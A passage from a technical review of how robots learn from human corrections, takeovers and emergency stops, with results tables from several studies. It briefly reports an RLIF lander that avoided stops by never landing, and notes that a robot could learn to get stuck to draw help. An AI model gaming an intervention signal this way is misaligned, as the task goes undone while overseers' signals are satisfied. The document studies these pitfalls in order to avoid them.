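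In the original cup example, the push onto the detour changed both the length and laptop features. If the expert also says "keep away from the laptop", the length weight stays near −1 and only the laptop weight changes. The one-feature rule gave the same result there, but it chose the feature based on the size of the changes, whereas the expert's words can identify the right feature even when another one changed more.

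In a simulated driving task with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.08 with QuickLAP and 0.59 with pushes alone. The gain was much smaller with real people. Fifteen non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voice:

| Measure | Push only | Language only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error (lower is better) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Understandable (seven-point scale) | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
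| Collaborative (seven-point scale) | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 |

The combined method had significantly lower error than pushes alone (p = 0.040) and language alone (p = 0.015). Participants also found it more understandable and collaborative than pushes alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. The language-only version also had access to which features the push had changed, so it wasn't a test of speech by itself.

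In Abi Nader and colleagues' simulations, the utterances referred directly to the robot's features, while real participants said things like "move to the right lane". One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it, and the combined update limited the resulting error. The method assumes that the language model's stated confidence is reasonably accurate.

Language can't supply a missing feature in this system, because the language model chooses from the robot's existing list. If the expert says "mind the laptop" and the model marks nothing as relevant, the weights barely move, which is the safe result. If it marks height because height changed, but its estimate of how much to shift the weight is uncertain, the update relies on the push and the robot again learns to hold the cup high. Her words would still give the designer the name of the feature to add,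 which a push can't.

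## What robots trained on takeovers and emergency stops show

Most of the evidence on expert corrections comes from robots that people supervise. The person watches and, when something goes wrong, either takes the controls and later hands them back or presses an emergency stop. These experiments test hard constraints and weights only indirectly, because most of the robots learn a policy or a score for every possible action rather than a reward function. The designers still had to decide how much weight to give a few minutes of expert control relative to a much larger record of the robot's own actions, and what to do if the expert is wrong.

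### Three constraints on an action score

The work closest to the hard-constraint design is by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*. Their learner gives each action a in state s a score Q(s, a), where lower is better, and the robot takes the action with the lowest score. They assume that the expert leaves the robot alone while it is doing well enough, takes over as soon as it isn't, and gives back control once it has recovered. Each run then provides three kinds of constraint, with B as the threshold for "good enough":

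- Q(s, a) ≤ B for actions the robot took while the expert left it alone
- Q(s, a) > B for the robot's last few actions before she took over
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for each action a she took herself and every alternative a′

The first constraint comes from the expert not intervening, a signal most other methods ignore. The second marks an action as bad without showing a better one. The third is much stronger, because it treats whatever the expert did at the controls as the best available action.

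Spencer and colleagues don't enforce these constraints strictly. They replace each one with a hinge penalty, which works much like a slack variable:

ℓ(good enough) = max(0, Q(s, a) − B)

ℓ(bad) = max(0, B − Q(s, a))

ℓ(expert's action) = Σ max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)), with the sum running over every alternative a′

The learner minimises the sum of the first two penalties plus λ times the third. If every action scores exactly B, all three penalties in this relaxation are zero, even though the strict second and third constraints would exclude that answer. This is the zero-reward problem again, and requiring a margin would solve it.

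The weight λ determines how much the expert's own actions count relative to the timing of her takeovers. A very large λ makes the learner equivalent to HG-DAgger, an earlier method that trains only on the expert's actions and ignores what she implied by not taking over. Spencer and colleagues give a small example of how this can fail. A robot turns left at one junction and reaches a bad second junction, where the expert takes over and demonstrates the way out. HG-DAgger can copy her perfectly at the second junction and still keep turning left at the first, because she never took over there. If λ is very small, the learner knows when she took over but not what she did.

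### The small car

The main test used a real one-tenth-scale car, which chose between 64 short manoeuvres and had to learn a sharp right turn. It scored each one with a weighted sum of features such as distance to the nearest obstacle. A human expert took over to prevent collisions and jerky steering. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before each takeover (about three metres of driving) as bad, and set λ to 1.

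| Method | Expert samples until collision-free | Total samples | Jerkiness | Average distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Copying full demonstrations | Not reached after 1,680 | Not reached after 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

HG-DAgger needed fewer expert samples than the constraint method to avoid collisions and kept slightly further from obstacles, but it weaved. Most of its training data showed the expert steering sharply out of trouble, so it learned to steer sharply. With the three constraints, the car drove 38% less jerkily because it also learned from the calm stretches when the expert didn't intervene. In simulation, though, the constraint method needed fewer expert samples, so HG-DAgger's advantage on that measure may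 not be general. These results come from one corner and one expert.

The comparison suggests that weighting an expert's actions very heavily can do harm even when she drives well. Her recoveries are good responses to emergencies, but they are a biased sample of good driving.

A fixed λ also allows the volume effect. The car was in control for 809 of the 1,120 samples, and that share tends to rise as a robot improves and the expert steps in less. If the designer simply adds up the penalties over the dataset, the unchallenged steps gradually dominate the total. Spencer and colleagues mention that λ could change as the dataset grows, but they kept it fixed.

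The experiments also varied how readily a simulated expert took over. An expert who stepped in too early slowed learning by preventing mistakes the robot could have learned from, and one who waited too long slowed it by giving too little guidance. So the value of a takeover depends partly on when the expert steps in, and a designer can't fix bad timing afterwards by choosing a better weight.

### An inconsistent expert

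In a final experiment, the learner had to drive in a racing game using only the pixels on the screen. The expert was a trained neural network that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so it took over in some states but not in similar ones. Both Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger improved quickly, then plateaued.

Spencer and colleagues' guarantee helps explain this. They prove that at least one of the score functions learned during training has an average loss close to that of the best fixed score function in hindsight. If the expert contradicts herself, even the best score function violates many of her constraints, so nearly matching it guarantees little. Hinge penalties let the learner find a solution anyway, but they couldn't recover a standard that the expert never applied consistently. The final policy also depended heavily on the starting weights.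 The experiment used only one inconsistent expert, so it doesn't show how much inconsistency a learner can tolerate.

### Weighting takeovers by the amount of other data

A simpler approach trains the robot to imitate both the expert's actions and its own, with extra weight on the expert's. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues introduced one version, Intervention Weighted Regression, in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020). People watched through a web browser as a simulated robot arm tried to thread a rod through a ring or put a pod into a coffee machine, and they took over by moving a smartphone. Both tasks have bottlenecks where a small error ruins the attempt, and people tend to take over just before one and hand back control just after.

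Each takeover sample gets the weight

α = (number of robot samples) / (number of takeover samples)

With 9,000 robot samples and 1,000 takeover samples, each takeover sample counts nine times as much as a robot sample, and with 90,000 robot samples it counts ninety times as much. The expert therefore always has half of the total influence. An expert whose corrections are combined with crowd data also needs a weight that grows with the amount of that data, or the crowd will eventually outweigh the expert.

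The training data includes the robot's own actions to keep the new policy close to the old one. If the policy changed too much between rounds, it would make new mistakes in situations where nobody had shown it how to recover.

Mandlekar and colleagues also trained three learners on the same datasets, which makes this the most useful experiment on weights in this literature. One learner gave all samples equal weight, one used α, and HG-DAgger discarded the robot's samples altogether, which amounts to an infinite weight on the takeovers. Each dataset came from one operator working with one of the three methods. These are the success rates on the threading task:

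| Learner | Data collected with HG-DAgger | Data collected with equal weights | Data collected with α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 80.0% | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Weight α | 87.3% | 84.7% | 87.3% |
| Takeovers only | 75.3% | 72.0% | 81.3% |

The intermediate weight did best on every dataset, and discarding the robot's data did worst. The intermediate weight beat equal weights by 10 points on one dataset but only 1.3 on another, with three training runs per condition, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. On the coffee task, with three operators, the weighted learner reached 87.5% and HG-DAgger 69.6%. A learner trained on an equivalent amount of full demonstrations reached 64.9%, which suggests that experts use their time better when they step in only where the robot struggles.

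This is good evidence for a large but finite w. It is weaker evidence about hard constraints, because under them the robot's data would still determine whatever the expert's actions left open, whereas HG-DAgger discards that data. The abundant data also came from the robot's own behaviour rather than from people's judgments about what they want, so the experiment can't show what happens when a biased crowd disagrees with the expert.

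Later systems used this approach on deployed robots. Sirius, the framework in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), lets a person supervise a working robot and continually retrains the policy with extra weight on takeovers. *ARMADA* (2025) adds automatic failure detection so that one person can supervise several robots. After two rounds of retraining, the share of time under human control fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and 8.8 with Sirius. ARMADA had more room for reduction because it rewinds the robot after a failure, which made its initial share of human control higher.

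### A forced label on every correction

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a large system that handles corrections more strictly. Its model, from the company Physical Intelligence, takes in camera images and an instruction in everyday language and outputs robot movements. The model learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and experts' takeovers. A second network, the value function, predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds. If an action leads to a better position than this network predicted, by more than a set threshold, the system labels it positive, and otherwise negative. The model trains on all the actions with their labels attached. When the robot is working, the model is prompted to produce only positive actions.

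The system labels every action an expert takes during a correction as positive, whatever the value function estimates. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrective actions. Elsewhere they acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and that corrections are better at fixing large mistakes than at improving speed. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the method to a humanoid robot for shops and keeps the same labeling rule.

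The forced label fixes how a correction is labelled in the training data, but it isn't a hard constraint on the policy. If an expert fumbles a cup while correcting the robot, the value function may score the fumble as a step backwards, but the label stays positive. The fumble is still only one training example, though, and no rule excludes policies that would act differently. A thousand positively labelled actions from similar situations can outweigh it, and they can outweigh a good correction in the same way.

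Forcing the label also isn't a form of weighting. Amin and colleagues contrast their method with weighted regression, which they say discards or heavily discounts much of the data. The full method more than doubled successful completions per hour on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot learned from its own attempts as well as from corrections, so these gains don't show whether forcing the label helped.

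### Avoiding stops without doing the task

Emergency stops carry even less information than takeovers, because the expert never shows what the robot should have done. The RLIF method (Luo et al., 2023) uses such signals by giving the robot a negative reward whenever a person intervenes, so the robot learns to avoid interventions.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that avoiding interventions can be a poor substitute for learning the task. In one simulation, a spacecraft has to land, and a supervisor stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid the ground altogether, so it received no stops but never landed.

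Pronovost and colleagues explain the failure by considering all the policies that produce the fewest stops. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy remains. If she stops only one dangerous manoeuvre, a huge number of policies remain, many of them useless. They measure how informative the stops are by the difference in true reward between the best and worst of these policies. They also prove that no rule for choosing among several remaining policies is right for every possible reward, so a designer needs some other source of information about the task to choose well.

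Their method, RIFT, uses a prior policy π₀, which might come from imitating demonstrations. At each step it subtracts a penalty for a stop and a penalty for departing from π₀:

−(probability of a stop) − ω · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and ω sets how strongly the robot keeps to its earlier behaviour. As ω approaches zero, the solution approaches the policy closest to π₀ among those with the fewest stops. The weighted objective therefore becomes a hard constraint in the limit, just as the Boltzmann model does when β goes to infinity.

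A version of the cup example shows why the prior helps. Suppose the arm can take the short path over the laptop, take the detour or stay still, and the expert stops it only on the short path. Its prior policy takes the short path 80% of the time, takes the detour 19% of the time and stays still 1% of the time. For a single choice like this, the best policy's probabilities are the prior probabilities multiplied by exp(−s/ω), where s is the chance of a stop, and rescaled to add up to one. With ω = 0.1, the arm takes the detour 95% of the time. Without the prior, it would be equally likely to take the detour or stay still, since neither leads to a stop.

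Suppose the expert also stops one detour in ten by accident. A robot that strictly minimises stops would never move. With ω = 0.1, the arm takes the detour 87% of the time, but with ω = 0.01 it stays still 99.9% of the time. ω can also be set too high. With ω = 1, the arm would choose the short path 60% of the time even if there were no accidental stops.

### Late, false and missed stops

Pronovost and colleagues tested how well both methods cope with an unreliable supervisor in the landing task. These are the success rates:

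| Supervisor's errors | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62–66% | 99% |
| Every stop comes 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Every stop comes 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| 80% chance of a false stop in each run | 47% | 92% |
| 99% chance of a false stop in each run | 59% | 61% |
| 80% chance of missing a stop at each step | 31% | 99% |
| 99% chance of missing a stop at each step | 20% | 95% |

The RLIF figures varied a lot between training runs, but the overall difference is clear. Missed stops hardly hurt RIFT's performance; they weaken the signal without changing its direction. False stops did more damage because each one ends the run, so the robot learns nothing about what would have come next.

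In another test, the supervisor deliberately stopped some descents that a skilled pilot would have made. RIFT learned to descend more slowly than its prior policy or the simulated expert, and some landers circled back for a second attempt if the first failed. In this case, the overly strict vetoes slowed the lander, but it still completed the task.

How the algorithm recorded a stop also mattered. Many reinforcement learning programs assume that no reward can follow the end of a run. When Pronovost and colleagues recorded stops this way, the robot learned to put avoiding them above everything else, even with the explicit penalty for a stop set to zero. It abandoned its prior policy, and its success rate collapsed. They fixed this by ending the recording at a stop but letting the algorithm estimate the value of continuing from there. A designer who means to give vetoes a moderate weight could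 therefore accidentally make them nearly absolute.

RIFT depends on a useful prior. A prior policy trained on the stop signal alone succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely improved on it. All the supervisors in these experiments were simulated. Most stopped the robot when a single action was worse than the best one by more than a set amount, but people don't seem to behave this way.

### When people step in

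In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising simulated robot arms on three tasks. The 24 runs contained about 200,000 steps. The researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used it to estimate V\*(s), the value of being in state s, and the value of each action. They then compared the moments when people took over with those when they didn't.

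The quality of the robot's latest action made almost no difference. Relative to the best available action, it was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. Progress over a longer stretch was much more informative:

progress = V\*(now) − V\*(k steps ago)

People tended to take over after this value had levelled off or fallen. They were reacting to the robot's lack of progress rather than to a single bad move.

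The constraint that the last action before a takeover was bad can be wrong. Suppose an arm spends 40 steps nudging a peg around the rim of a hole, and a person takes over because none of the nudges has worked, though each was reasonable. Spencer and colleagues' rule, with its 15-step window, labels the last 15 nudges bad and the first 25 good enough, although all 40 are much the same. A learner that treats these labels as hard constraints would discard every score function that rates the nudges equally, including the correct function. A learner that uses a finite penalty could recover, but more takeovers of the same kind would keep pushing it in the wrong direction.

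The designer could fit the evidence better by requiring only that the robot made less progress over the last k steps than the person was prepared to accept. For a learner that infers rewards, this requirement applies to a whole segment of the trajectory instead of one action. It is similar to Wang's use of timing, which compares stretches of behaviour before a correction. The learner would also have to treat silence more cautiously, since a person who is waiting to see whether the robot recovers hasn't approved of what it is doing.

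The finding doesn't apply to every intervention. The people in this study watched slow manipulation tasks, where waiting does little harm. Someone who sees a car heading for a wall reacts to what it will do in the next second, and the expert in the small-car experiment was told to prevent collisions. A designer could reasonably apply the last-action constraint to an emergency stop near an obstacle but not to a takeover from a stalled arm.

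Assumptions about when people take over can also change which method looks best. MILE, a 2025 method by Korkmaz and Bıyık, models the decision to step in as a noisy choice that depends on what the person would have done and what they expect the robot to do. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated person who usually steps in when progress stalls, and used it to rank six learning methods. The ranking exactly matched the one from real participants, while simulated people who reacted to single bad actions ranked the methods less accurately. The match is encouraging, but the human ranking came from only four participants, and the researchers had tuned the simulated person on real takeovers.

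### Using imperfect takeovers as hints

In the same study, people's corrections were also worse than their full demonstrations and often didn't raise the value of the robot's position. The fully trained robot generally preferred different actions in the same states, and those actions had higher estimated value. Some of these disagreements were probably differences in strategy, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Both grasps are acceptable, but a constraint that the person's action beats every alternative would rule out the one the person didn't choose. Jin and colleagues warned of the same problem with two acceptable routes around an obstacle.

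Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a takeover as a hint about where to explore. Their method, Q-OIL, gives a small bonus to actions the person took, on top of a reward for completing the task. It keeps two value estimates, one with the bonus and one without, and uses the second to judge future states. Otherwise the bonus would also raise the estimated value of the failures that caused the takeover, and the robot could learn to get stuck so that someone would help it. In simulation, Q-OIL worked well over a fiftyfold range of bonus sizes, while a version with a single estimate failed when the bonus was large.

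Q-OIL's bonus loses influence as the robot improves and people step in less often, while Intervention Weighted Regression gives each takeover more weight as robot data accumulates. Both approaches can be sensible because Q-OIL has an independent signal of success that can override a poor correction. Without such a signal, letting the expert's influence fade would leave the decision to the crowd.

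Four people then tested six methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rate. HG-DAgger learned something but copied the flaws in people's corrections, and RLIF failed to learn within the time allowed. With a pretrained model controlling two real arms, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 attempts, while the next-best method never did. On a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of ten attempts, compared with 30% for the other method. That method was Q-OIL without the bonus for the expert's actions, so a mild preference for those actions seems to have helped even though they were imperfect.

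### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains a learner with hard constraints and a learner with weights on the same expert data while varying both the amount of other data and the expert's error rate. Mandlekar and colleagues changed the weight on fixed datasets, but didn't test hard constraints or vary the expert's errors. Pronovost and colleagues varied the errors, but compared methods that differed in whether they used a prior policy. Spencer and colleagues softened their strict constraints before training, so we can't tell from their results how the strict version would have performed. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' tests with people, the methods differed in many ways besides how they encoded a takeover, and each run produced its own set of takeovers.

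A simulated arm with a known reward would be enough for a first test. Researchers could record one set of expert corrections, make none, 5% or 20% of them wrong, and add one, ten or a hundred times as many crowd judgements. They could then train both learners on all nine combinations and score their behaviour under the true reward. Half of the tests should use random slips, and the other half should use a single mistake that the expert repeats.
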